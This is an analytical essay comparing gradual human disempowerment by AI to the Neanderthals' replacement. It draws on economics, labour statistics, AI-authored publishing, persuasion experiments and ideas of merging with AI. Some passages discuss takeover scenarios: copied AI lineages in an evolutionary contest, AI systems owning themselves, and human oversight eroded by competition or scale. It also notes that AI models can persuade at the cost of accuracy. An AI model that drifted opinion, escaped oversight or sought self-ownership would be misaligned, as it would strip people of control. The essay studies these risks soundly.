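People make AI systems, whereas Neanderthals had no say in what *Homo sapiens* was like. Freitas-Groff gives this as one reason the species-based estimates could be too high, but leans slightly towards their being too low, because an AI system could far exceed human intelligence and improve itself. Control over AI design is also unevenly shared, since the companies that build the systems decide most of what they do, and the people who might lose their jobs to AI usually have little say.

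AI systems also rely on supply chains that people built and still operate, including the factories, mines, power stations and repair crews that their chips need. *Homo sapiens*, by contrast, could hunt reindeer without help from Neanderthals. As long as AI depends on human workers, they have some leverage, and an AI economy that abandoned people entirely would soon break down. This protection lasts only until machines can do that work too. It is also weaker against relative disempowerment, since people could keep the power stations running with little influence over how the electricity is used.

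AI systems also differ from human populations in how they reproduce. A human population needs decades to turn a small advantage into more adults, whereas an operator can copy an AI system as soon as there is hardware to run it on. The supply of chips and electricity limits the growth in AI copies, so the number of generations that replacement takes in a Neanderthal model cannot be converted into years of AI development. Each new copy also has every improvement made to the original, while a useful skill among Ice Age hunters had to pass from person to person and could be lost.

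The Scientific American article points out that machines don't need oxygen or food, and that new forms of life often leave old ways of living intact. Bacteria, for example, still thrive long after plants and animals appeared. Machines could likewise leave room for people, but their needs overlap because both use energy and land.

Finally, AI systems are not a single population, since they have different makers and owners and often work for people who compete with one another. But *Homo sapiens* also lived in separate bands and needed no common purpose to spread across Europe, so the two cases differ less than this suggests. Division among AI systems may not protect people. *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and that with no dominant authority to stop it, a single lineage intent on spreading would be enough to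 start an evolutionary contest.

Some humans can own AI systems, which has no clear prehistoric parallel. The Scientific American article predicts mixtures of people and machines, such as a company with a human owner and AI running its operations and research. When such a company replaces its staff with AI, the staff lose income and influence, but the owner gains, at least at first. No Neanderthal band is known to have benefited from the spread of *Homo sapiens* in this way, or to have had a reason to speed it up.

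## Whether small advantages would displace people

A small competitive advantage eliminates a resident population if both populations need the same limited resources, the advantage lasts, and the residents have no refuge or separate niche. We have to decide what corresponds to each population before we can check these conditions for AI and people.

### What competes and what spreads

In the case of AI, the competitors are firms, government agencies and working methods that use more or less human labour, rather than people and AI systems as two rival groups. Suppose one insurer settles claims with 100 clerks, and another settles as many with ten clerks and AI. If the second insurer's costs are five per cent lower, it can cut its prices and win customers. The practice of settling claims with little human labour then spreads. The clerks who lose their jobs stay alive, and some may own shares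 in the insurer that outcompeted their employer.

A practice can spread because the firms that use it grow, or because other firms copy it. Growth alone is slow when the advantage is small. If AI-heavy insurers grew five per cent a year faster than the rest, they would take 188 years to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the market under the replacement-time formula. Copying is much faster, since other insurers can buy the same AI system.

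In the models, Neanderthals could have survived by copying what gave modern humans their advantage. The insurer also survives by copying its competitors, but its clerks lose their jobs because it is copying a way to do the work without them.

Selection is weaker among government agencies, which seldom go bankrupt. They may still adopt AI to save money, or because a rival state has done so.

### Why the pressure could last

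Kulveit and colleagues expect that the pressure to replace people will continue after AI has taken over routine work. AI systems may eventually make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies. A firm whose managers review each decision would then be slower than a firm without such review, so competition could remove human oversight as well as human labour.

AI labour is also easy to expand, because firms can copy the systems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What about the horses* estimates that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker about 20 minutes. Employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for human workers, and AI has few equivalent costs. AI could therefore be cheaper to use without being better at the job, though governments could change the part of the cost difference that comes from minimum wages and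 social contributions.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect AI to take it over. If students decide against seven years of training in translation, fewer good human translators will be available in ten years, and publishers will have more reason to use AI even if it has improved less than expected. Similarly, in one Neanderthal model, a shrinking population loses the skills that would have kept it competitive. But a shortage of translators would also raise their pay, which could draw some students back.

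### A gap that is neither small nor constant

Flores's model gives the newcomers one small, fixed advantage, whereas the gap between AI and people differs enormously from task to task. Computers multiply ten-digit numbers far more cheaply than any person, but Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, point out that many other tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with human workers. The gap can also switch from favouring people to favouring AI within one career, as software improves and computing gets cheaper.

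A model in which a five per cent advantage slowly compounds therefore fits AI badly. A large advantage is more dangerous, because newcomers then need less overlap with residents to exclude them. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, newcomers with a two per cent advantage in carrying capacity exclude residents only if the two overlap almost completely. If the newcomers' carrying capacity is ten times the residents', they need to affect the residents only about a tenth as strongly as the residents affect one another. Where AI costs more than people, however, competition gives firms no reason to switch to it.

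Part of the small-gap argument does apply to AI. A customer who sees no difference between two services will usually buy the cheaper one, even if it is only slightly cheaper.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists doubt that AI would leave people without work even if it were better than people at everything. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two producers can gain from trade as long as they differ in what they give up to make each good. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* applies this principle to AI.

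Suppose an economy produces only designs and meals:

| | Designs per hour | Meals per hour | Designs given up for each meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI system | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| One person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI system is 20 times as good as a person at designing and twice as good at cooking. But a person gives up far less design work to cook a meal than the system does, so people have the comparative advantage in cooking.

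A group of 100 AI systems and a group of 100 people could live separately, each dividing its time equally between the two goods. In an hour, the AI systems would produce 1,000 designs and 500 meals, and the people would produce 50 designs and 250 meals, for a total of 1,050 designs and 750 meals.

If all the people cook instead, they make 500 meals. Only 25 AI systems then have to cook the other 250, and the remaining 75 produce 1,500 designs. Everyone can eat as before, and there are 450 more designs.

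In this example, people get the whole gain from trade. Some AI systems cook and others design, so a meal must sell for two designs. At any other price, the systems' owners would move them all to the better-paid work. People can keep 250 meals and sell the other 250 for 500 designs, ten times as many as they used to make.

In Noahpinion's example, an hour of AI doctoring is worth $1,000 and an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. If the same computing power could earn $2,000 in engineering, using it for medicine would be wasteful, so the human doctor keeps the job. Noahpinion argues that this stays true however much computing power there is, because a richer society keeps finding more valuable uses for it.

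### When trade fails to protect people

The doctor's job depends on the owner having to choose between medicine and engineering. If another unit of computing power costs $50 an hour, the owner can buy one and do both. Competition between AI doctors would then push their hourly price down towards $50. The human doctor, whose work is worth a fifth as much per hour, could charge about $10.

Noahpinion accepts that the argument needs a limit on AI that does not apply to people, and presents well-paid work as a possibility. Chips may be such a limit, since the cost of building a chip factory has doubled about every four years. In a 2026 interview with two economists, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that the H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out. This is some evidence that chips are scarce now, and it supports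 Noahpinion's claim about demand, but it does not show that supply will never catch up.

A very low wage does not necessarily make people poor. In the two-good economy, a person cooks half as many meals an hour as an AI system and so earns half its hourly cost. If that cost falls from $20 to $2, the wage drops from $10 to $1. But the price of a meal also falls, from $2 to 20 cents, so an hour's work still buys five meals.

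People become poorer if they need things whose prices do not fall with the cost of AI, such as land, energy, and food, which requires both. The 100-watt problem, from the comments on *What about the horses*, shows how this could happen. A human needs roughly 100 watts to stay alive. Suppose an AI system runs on ten watts and does twice as much work as a person at the job where people compare best with AI. If energy were the only scarce resource, the person would still have a comparative advantage in that job, but their work would be worth only five watts, a twentieth of what they need to survive.

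This is roughly what happened to horses. They could still pull things after cars arrived, but the city land and labour they required had better uses. *What about the horses* argues that people are safer because AI is not a perfect substitute for them. A perfect substitute would have to be better by the same factor at every task, and according to the post, engines nearly met this condition for horses. Commenters reply that engines' advantage over horses also varied by task, and that this did not help most horses once factories could mass-produce engines.

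Differences between people and AI ensure that people are relatively better at something, but the commenters are right that this work may not pay enough to live on. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* and *Why I'm worried about job loss* both distinguish having something to sell from having enough jobs at a decent wage. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* adds that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains. The post's argument about ownership is better, since people can own AI systems and horses never owned engines.

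### An economy in which AI can do all valuable work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy where computers can do every kind of valuable work and computing power grows without limit. The amount done of any kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is the computing power used for that work, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. If α is large, AI can do the work but may be too expensive to use.

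Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with energy production or logistics. Other work is supplementary, which may include hospitality and the arts. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, because any part done by people alone would stay the same size while everything else grew, and would hold the economy back. People can still do this work alongside AI, like the cooks in the two-good economy.

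If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + C)

Here Q is all the computing power in the economy, C is the amount that would replace every human worker, and A is the output from each unit. Workers earn A × C and the owners of computing power earn A × Q, so labour's share of income is C/(Q + C). The table sets A at 1 and C at 100.

| Computing power | Total output | Workers' income | Workers' share |
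|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers' income stays at 100 while their share falls towards zero. Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their pre-AI level. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so employers in a competitive economy have to pay them at least that much.

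The argument covers total wages, so some workers could still lose. It also assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone need land and energy, they have to bid for them against the AI economy. Restrepo replies that wages and land income combined would still rise, and that AI would help expand the supply of energy and land. A rising total would help people who own land, but a worker who rents a home could be worse off.

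Restrepo's model therefore leads to relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment. Human work continues in the model but comes to matter very little, whereas competitive exclusion would eliminate it. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the model nobody would miss us. Implicit alignment depends on people being needed, so people could lose that protection even while their wages held up.

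The model's end point may be a long way off. Restrepo estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and, using a 2023 estimate, that all the world's computers together perform 10²¹, as much as only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. However, AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same work.

### When wages and labour's share move apart

Whether wages fall along with labour's share depends on how easily employers can switch between people and AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is higher when switching is easier. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), adding AI lowers labour's share if σ is above 1, but lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α. Here α is the weight of ordinary capital, such as buildings, in production. If α is one third, adding AI raises wages but lowers labour's share for any σ between 1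 and 3.

Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI. *What about the horses* cites estimates just under 2 for substitution between high-skilled and low-skilled people, which would fall in the range where wages rise. But σ could increase as AI learns to do more of what people do. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which machines are perfect substitutes for workers. Adding machines then has the same effect as adding workers who share the same buildings and equipment, so wages fall unless that capital grows too.

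### Disputes over full automation

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour can keep a fixed share of income if one essential physical task remains impossible to automate. With a standard production function in which physical work has a weight of 20 per cent, labour's share settles at 20 per cent however much computing power there is. Restrepo's model instead assumes that AI can do every task at some finite cost, and which assumption holds depends on robotics.

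*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that checking AI's work is another bottleneck. On this view people would still be needed, because somebody has to decide what AI should do, verify the results and accept liability for them. But firms may not pay for the checking. The paper itself warns that unverified AI work could look productive while damaging the wider economy. If a firm keeps the savings from skipping checks and others bear the damage, competition favours firms that skip them. Verification would then protect jobs only if courts or regulators made firms liable for bad work.

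Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers would gain from full automation. Restrepo compares an economy without AI to one with complete automation, but our economy is already partly automated, and moving from there to full automation could lower wages. Owners of AI might also gain enough political power to change how income is divided, and workers might then be paid less than their work is worth.

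The same critics think the transition could be slow. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to four per cent in 2015–2018, although the parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper for some of these tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. These are good reasons to doubt a fast transition, but they do not show that people would keep a lasting niche.

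### Work that people want people to do

For workers, the closest equivalent to a separate niche is work that customers value because a person does it. The economist Imas calls this the relational sector in *What will be scarce?* and includes teaching, nursing, hospitality and the arts in it.

Imas expects the sector to grow as automation makes other goods cheap. About 40 per cent of American workers farmed in 1900 and under two per cent do now, because people spent their savings from cheaper food on other things. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is larger for restaurants, entertainment and education. Starbucks cut staff and automated more of its work, then decided this had been a mistake and hired more baristas. The Economic Innovation Group's *A Reason for Optimism in a New Age of Automation* (2026) likewise cites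 jobs that machines could have taken long ago but customers still prefer people to do.

Imas also reports an experiment in which people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. This supports the idea that a human maker adds value, but art is a favourable case, since someone who pays extra for a human artist may not do so for a human accountant.

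In the interview with Patel, the economist Phil Trammell objected that automation also creates new things to buy. A Mongolian in 1400 might have predicted that once horses, yurts and yogurt became plentiful, people would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people bought things no one had imagined, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Patel added that people will buy from the machine economy, but machines have no use for a human barista, so money would flow out of the human economy without a similar amount returning.

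Imas accepts that labour's share may shrink but expects it to stay substantial. A substantial share is much less certain than the survival of some relational work, which could continue while its share of the economy shrank.

### Niches made by law and ownership

Governments can create niches for people by requiring that a human do certain work, such as judging court cases or practicing medicine. Such a rule protects people's jobs more reliably than their influence. A doctor who has to approve 500 AI diagnoses a day is employed but decides very little. Firms might also move the work to countries without the rule.

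Noahpinion favours laws that limit the land and energy data centres can use, because they would protect the resources people need to live without reserving any particular job for them. Such laws would also help keep AI scarce, which comparative advantage requires.

Ownership and transfers could support people without paid work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* suggests giving workers a small part of the output from AI, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource. The amounts needed could be small relative to the owners' income. In the last row of the table for Restrepo's model, workers earn 100 and the owners of computing power earn 9,900, so a one per cent tax on the owners would nearly double workers' income.

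Whether people would receive such payments is a political question, and by then they would have lost much of the leverage that comes from being needed. Shares in AI companies would give them a more secure claim as long as governments enforced property rights, but people who own nothing would still need transfers.

### What employment and pay show so far

In the United States, labour's share of income has fallen but employment has held up fairly well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a preliminary labour share of 53.0 per cent for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The bureau first reported 53.8 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, then also a record low, but it has since revised its data, so the size of the fall between the two quarters is uncertain. Both figures cover businesses outside farming and exclude government,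 so they are hard to compare with the long-run figure of about 60 per cent for the whole economy.

Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, output in these businesses rose by 2.3 per cent and hours worked by 0.2 per cent. Output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent, while hourly pay and benefits grew by 1.0 per cent after inflation. People worked about as much as before and earned slightly more, but received a smaller share of what the economy produced.

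The latest jobs figures are weaker. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that economists had expected 90,000 new jobs that month. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent. One economist Rainey quotes nevertheless thought the economy was at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

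None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Imas told Patel that employment among people of prime working age was at its highest since the record of 2000. Imas also cited research finding that labour's share has not fallen at all if the accounting rules are kept constant. Under Restrepo's model, we would expect labour's share to fall while employment stayed steady, but that pattern has other possible causes, and many economists think the decline began decades before AI could do much office work.

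People could also be displaced while employment stays steady. Automation replaced American telephone operators over about 20 years from 1920, and many of them took lower-paid jobs. Better evidence would come from comparing pay and hours in firms that use a lot of AI with those in similar firms that use little.

### Which conditions hold

| Condition | Where it holds | What is open | What policy could change |
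|---|---|---|---|
| Same limiting resources | Workers and AI compete for the same customers and budgets when buyers do not care who does the work | Whether AI will make land and energy too expensive for people | Limits on the land and energy that data centres use |
| Lasting advantage | Tasks where AI is already cheaper and firms can easily expand it | Physical work, checking, and the future cost of computing power | Taxes and rules that make people dearer to employ than AI |
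| No refuge or separate niche | Work that nobody prefers a human to do and no law reserves for one | How much people will pay for human work as they get richer | Legal requirements for a human, ownership of AI, and transfers |

The conditions already hold for some tasks, and a firm that keeps people in those tasks may lose to one that does not. They do not yet hold for people's place in the economy as a whole. Competition could remove people from the economy entirely only if AI outbid them for what they need to live on, and governments and owners let that happen. Labour's share of income can fall close to zero even if neither happens.

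## Whether swamping and absorption apply to AI

Unlike competitive exclusion, swamping doesn't require newcomers to have an advantage, only that enough of them keep coming. With AI, the human share of work, published text, decisions or participants in a debate could shrink while the number of people stays the same.

Suppose people publish 100 articles a day about a city's politics and AI systems publish ten. If human output stays constant and AI output doubles every year, the human share falls from 91 per cent to 24 per cent in five years and to 1 per cent in ten. Whether the human writers lose influence depends on how readers choose what to read and on whether anyone makes decisions by counting articles.

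### Current measures of the human share

About half of new English-language articles on the web may already be written by AI. For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the search-marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 articles from a public archive of web pages. The AI share rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, reached about half in November 2024 and stayed roughly level until the sample ended in May 2025. The figure is rough, because detectors misclassify some articles and many publishers keep their pages out of the archive.

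Mathematics has more recent figures, based on authors' own statements about their AI use. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* reports that the share of mathematics preprints (papers posted online before peer review) acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie checked by hand 152 papers from one week in September, in two branches of the subject. About 35 per cent reported using AI for the mathematics and another 5 per cent for language, typesetting or figures, while 56 per cent had no statement about AI.

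These counts cover different sets of papers, and disclosure rates are a poor measure of AI use. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library cites 2025 research in which up to 22 per cent of computer science papers showed signs of AI use. The researchers read 200 of the papers and found that only about 1 per cent disclosed it. Disclosure could also rise without any change in use. De Bie reports that the publisher Springer plans to require AI statements on all new submissions by the end of the year.

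A disclosure also reveals little about how much the AI did. In August, only 6 per cent of mathematics preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, thinks it is a mistake anyway to measure the machine's share of the work, and that the test should be whether people can still understand, evaluate and redirect the work, and answer for it. A mathematician who gets half of a proof from AI passes this test if they understand all of it, while one who signs a proof they can't follow fails even if AI supplied only a tenth.

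*Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes a related argument about mathematics as a whole, that theorems and proofs are the part we can count but the real product is human understanding. If so, AI could produce nearly all the theorems without mathematicians losing what they most value. Both arguments are convincing about a single piece of work, but they help less when thousands of pieces compete for the same readers.

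### Where numbers matter

Suppose a mathematician has time for 20 papers a month and picks them at random. If the number of papers doubles and AI wrote all the extra ones, ten of the 20 will be AI papers on average, and human authors will lose half their readers. If the mathematician instead reads what colleagues recommend, human authors may lose no readers. Search engines can have a similar effect. In a companion study, Graphite found that people had written 86 per cent of the articles in Google's search results, although AI was producing about half of all new articles.

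Such filtering takes work. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements of how authors used AI. The essay is part of a series about papers that have become easy to produce but still take a lot of work to referee. Referees who know which lemma came from a model at least know which part to check most carefully.

Numbers also matter when officials treat them as a sign of public opinion. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (*Fake Comments*, 2021). One college student submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software. The commission wasn't bound by the count and went ahead with the repeal, but the real comments were a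 small minority of the record. With current AI, a student could make every fake comment different, so they would be harder to filter out.

The human share matters much less where people hold votes, property or vetoes. AI systems cannot vote, so adding a billion of them would not change each citizen's share of the electorate. Someone who owns 51 per cent of a company can control it however many AI agents it runs. In the migration models, such rights correspond to territories that newcomers cannot occupy.

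This protection lasts only as long as the rules do. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems could in effect own themselves, in which case property would no longer be reserved for people. People can also keep a right after losing the ability to use it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely. For example, a board might have the right to veto any of 10,000 decisions a day but have time to examine only ten.

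Academic authorship is also reserved for humans. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) explains that most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which does not allow AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026) defends the same rule for AI systems that carry out research independently, and would make the scientists who use them responsible for overseeing the work, disclosing it and answering questions about it. Under such a rule, all authors are human even if AI does nearly all the research.

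The rule is a choice that people could change. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, reserves authorship for humans. According to Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, several mathematicians refused to sign because they thought an AI system that produces a valid proof can sometimes deserve to be called its author. The post defends the declaration as a political statement and does not claim that the position follows from the concept of an author. That seems right, and it means that authorship will stay reserved for humans only as long as enough people support the rule. The rule also does not ensure that human authors understand their papers.

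### The arXiv cap as a limit on inflow

In the migration and dilution models, the outcome depends on whether newcomers keep coming, and residents cannot slow or stop them because the modeller sets the rate. But people can limit what AI adds, as the preprint server arXiv has tried to do.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's reasons for limiting submissions. The server received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the number roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. Before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many anyone could submit, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than usual. On October 1 arXiv imposed a temporary limit.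 According to Avasthi (2026), each submitter may send in two papers a month and have three under consideration at once, and rejected papers count towards the total.

The cap controls inflow only loosely because it restricts each submitter, so the total can keep growing if more people submit. With 40,000 submitters, it would allow 80,000 papers a month. It also does not apply to co-authors, and the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

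The cap also applies equally to human and AI papers, so it raises the human share only if the people who would exceed it rely more on AI than others do. They probably do, since few people can write more than two papers a month unaided, but the cap will block some good papers.

Avasthi objects that human capacity now determines how much science enters the record. Someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight can get from a question to an answer in days, and Avasthi regards the result as human science because a person chose the question and judged the answer. The limit is a real drawback, but accepting only what people can check also lets them keep a say in what enters the record. If arXiv handed the checking to AI systems, it could accept far more papers, but people would no longer control which ones it accepted.

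Authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension from arXiv, according to CERN Courier (2026). This rule removes careless papers but not competent AI-written ones, so it will do less to limit the flow of AI-written papers as models improve. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that the pause was meant to relieve moderators, push authors towards other outlets and give the server time to write a policy. Those other outlets weaken any limit set by a single server, because a paper it turns away can still compete for readers elsewhere.

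### Isolation without small numbers

Most of the fragility account doesn't apply to people today, because inbreeding, Allee effects and bad luck threaten populations of hundreds or thousands, and there are more than eight billion people. Only the finding about connections between groups might carry over. In the Cantabria simulations, Neanderthal groups failed to recover once *Homo sapiens* occupied the land between them. AI systems could separate people in a looser sense, if people go to them for advice, company or collaboration they used to seek from one another.

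De Bie's survey of 152 papers contains a small example. De Bie wrote personally to each paper's authors, partly in the hope of some human contact, and some of the 33 replies were AI-generated.

The parallel is weak, though, because two people who usually communicate through AI can still meet, whereas a Neanderthal band that lost touch with its neighbours could run out of mates. AI translation also connects people who share no language. Isolation would be more dangerous to small communities, such as the practitioners of a craft or the few thousand speakers of a language, because crafts and languages disappear if too few people learn them.

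### What could take the place of interbreeding

People and AI systems cannot have children together, so biological absorption is impossible. But they could still mix in three other ways: AI systems learn from human culture, people rely on AI for judgement, and people or institutions could merge with AI.

Developers train AI models on enormous amounts of human writing, so the models have already absorbed much of human culture, as *Homo sapiens* absorbed some Neanderthal genes. But those genes survived even though the Neanderthals did not. Likewise, AI models could still imitate human poets and explain human constitutions after living poets and citizens had lost all influence.

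Human culture could also become diluted within AI. If AI-written text replaces a fixed fraction of the human writing in the training data for each new generation of models, the human share shrinks towards zero, as the Neanderthal share does in the dilution model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained models on the output of earlier models and found that rare material vanished first. But Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that models did not deteriorate in this way if AI text was added to the original human data instead of replacing it. The human share of the data still fell with each generation, so human data can prevent this deterioration even as its share shrinks, provided the original data is kept.

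Reliance on AI for judgement mixes the two in the other direction. Bjerre cites a 2026 randomised trial with 70 clinicians, in which AI as a second opinion raised the accuracy of diagnoses from 75 to 82 per cent. The doctors kept responsibility, so on Bjerre's test they lost nothing. But they may become less skilled at working without AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients could explain part of the fall. If the doctors did lose skill, they were becoming less able to check the system they relied on.

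People may also be unable to tell how far the mixing has gone. In *Feels like thinking*, Requarth (2026) expects writers and scholars who use AI to insist that their ideas are their own, but argues that they may be unable to judge whether this is true.

### AI's influence on language and opinion

Experiments support Requarth's worry. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Most had not noticed the assistant's influence.

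Conversation can have a larger effect. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 AI models. The models changed people's minds, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, whereas in ordinary life people can end the chat or hear the other side.

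In both experiments, researchers chose which way to push opinion. If a company or government did the same, influence would pass from one group of people to another, and humanity as a whole would not lose any. Gradual disempowerment requires opinion to drift in a direction no person chose, for example because a model learned to say whatever keeps users talking. The experiments show that models could cause such a drift, but they did not test whether this happens.

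AI also affects culture when it isn't being used to persuade anyone. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some of about 300 writers story ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, but those stories were also more alike, so help that benefited each writer made the collection as a whole less varied.

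People can keep using habits they picked up from AI when they aren't using it. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined hundreds of thousands of academic talks on YouTube and found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", became more common in speech after its release. This is close to introgression, since the words pass from AI into human speech and may then spread from person to person. It is also harmless, just as a few Neanderthal genes did not make *Homo sapiens* a different population.

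Influence of this kind can even strengthen human judgement. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players. After AI programs began to beat the best players, human moves became better and more original. However, Go players have a strong reason to learn from the programs because they have to compete without them. Writers and officials can usually keep using an AI assistant while they work, so they may have less reason to learn from it.

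### Merging as a way to survive

Some people think merging with AI is the best outcome available. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, argued in *The Merge* (2017) that two species that both want to be dominant will conflict, and that it would be better to have everyone on one team. He thought the merger could involve electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot, and that it had already begun with phones. In the 2024 forum debate about AI and the Neanderthals, Barnett suggested that merging with AI may be people's best hope of surviving in the long run, as merging with modern humans perhaps was for the Neanderthals.

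The argument is strongest if people who stay separate from AI would lose to it, because a person who shares in the abilities of AI systems has less to fear from competing with them.

The human part of a merged mind may contribute very little. *The unbearable slowness of being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that people process information at about ten bits per second in tasks such as typing and speaking, and predicts that a brain implant would face the same limit. If the machine half is millions of times faster, people will be tempted to let it act without waiting for the human half. Interbreeding between two finite populations eventually produces a stable mixture, but a merger with AI has no natural stopping point, because the machine half could be upgraded every year while the human half stayed the same.

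Merging with AI could also leave people more dependent than before, because a company that runs an implant or assistant can alter or withdraw it. Absorption describes what happens to a whole population only if it reaches nearly everyone. People who could not afford to merge, or did not want to, would face competition from those who had.

Institutions can merge with AI without any implants. In a ministry, for example, officials might set the aims and AI systems draft the rules, with neither able to produce the result alone. Such mixtures are much more likely than merged brains in the near future. As with merged brains, the human contribution can shrink, in this case until officials only sign what the AI drafts, while the ministry keeps its name, building and human minister.

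### AI systems as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) took the idea of absorption further in *Mind Children*. He expected intelligent machines to inherit human culture and develop it beyond what people could manage. He thought of these machines as humanity's children, and parents do not usually regard it as a disaster when their children surpass them.

The economist Robin Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, also sees AI systems as descendants, since people make them and train them on human writing. Hanson argues that much of the fear of AI is fear of a changed future. Our values would shock many of our ancestors, and our biological descendants' values would probably shock us, with or without AI. On this view, someone who accepts that kind of change in biological descendants needs a reason to reject it in artificial ones.

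Human children inherit culture, but they also inherit needs and feelings such as hunger, fear of pain and a wish for company, which have probably kept human values within some range for as long as there have been humans. AI systems inherit only what training gives them, and companies choose the training largely for what sells. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) imagines a society with advanced technology in which nobody is conscious, and compares it to a Disneyland without children. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences or could have them, but if they don't, a culture that only they carried on would benefit no one.

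Children ordinarily take over as their parents age and die, so the parents lose little they would otherwise have kept. AI systems could take over from people who still have decades to live. Hanson's comparison weakens the demand that the distant future should resemble the present, but it does much less to address the losses of people who are alive when the change happens, and gradual disempowerment is largely about them.

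### What would have to survive

Whether the Neanderthals survived through absorption depends on whether we mean their genes or their existence as a people. For humanity, survival could refer to at least three things, some of which could last without the others: human values, human agency (people's ability to decide what happens) and institutions that people run separately from AI.

| Outcome | Human values | Human agency | Separate human institutions |
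|---|---|---|---|
| People die out, and AI systems carry on human aims | Survive | Lost | Lost |
| AI systems look after people well, but nobody can overrule them | Survive | Lost | May survive |
| People run their own towns and schools at the edge of an AI economy | Survive | Survives locally | Survive |
| People and AI merge, and the human part can still refuse | Survive | Survives | Lost |

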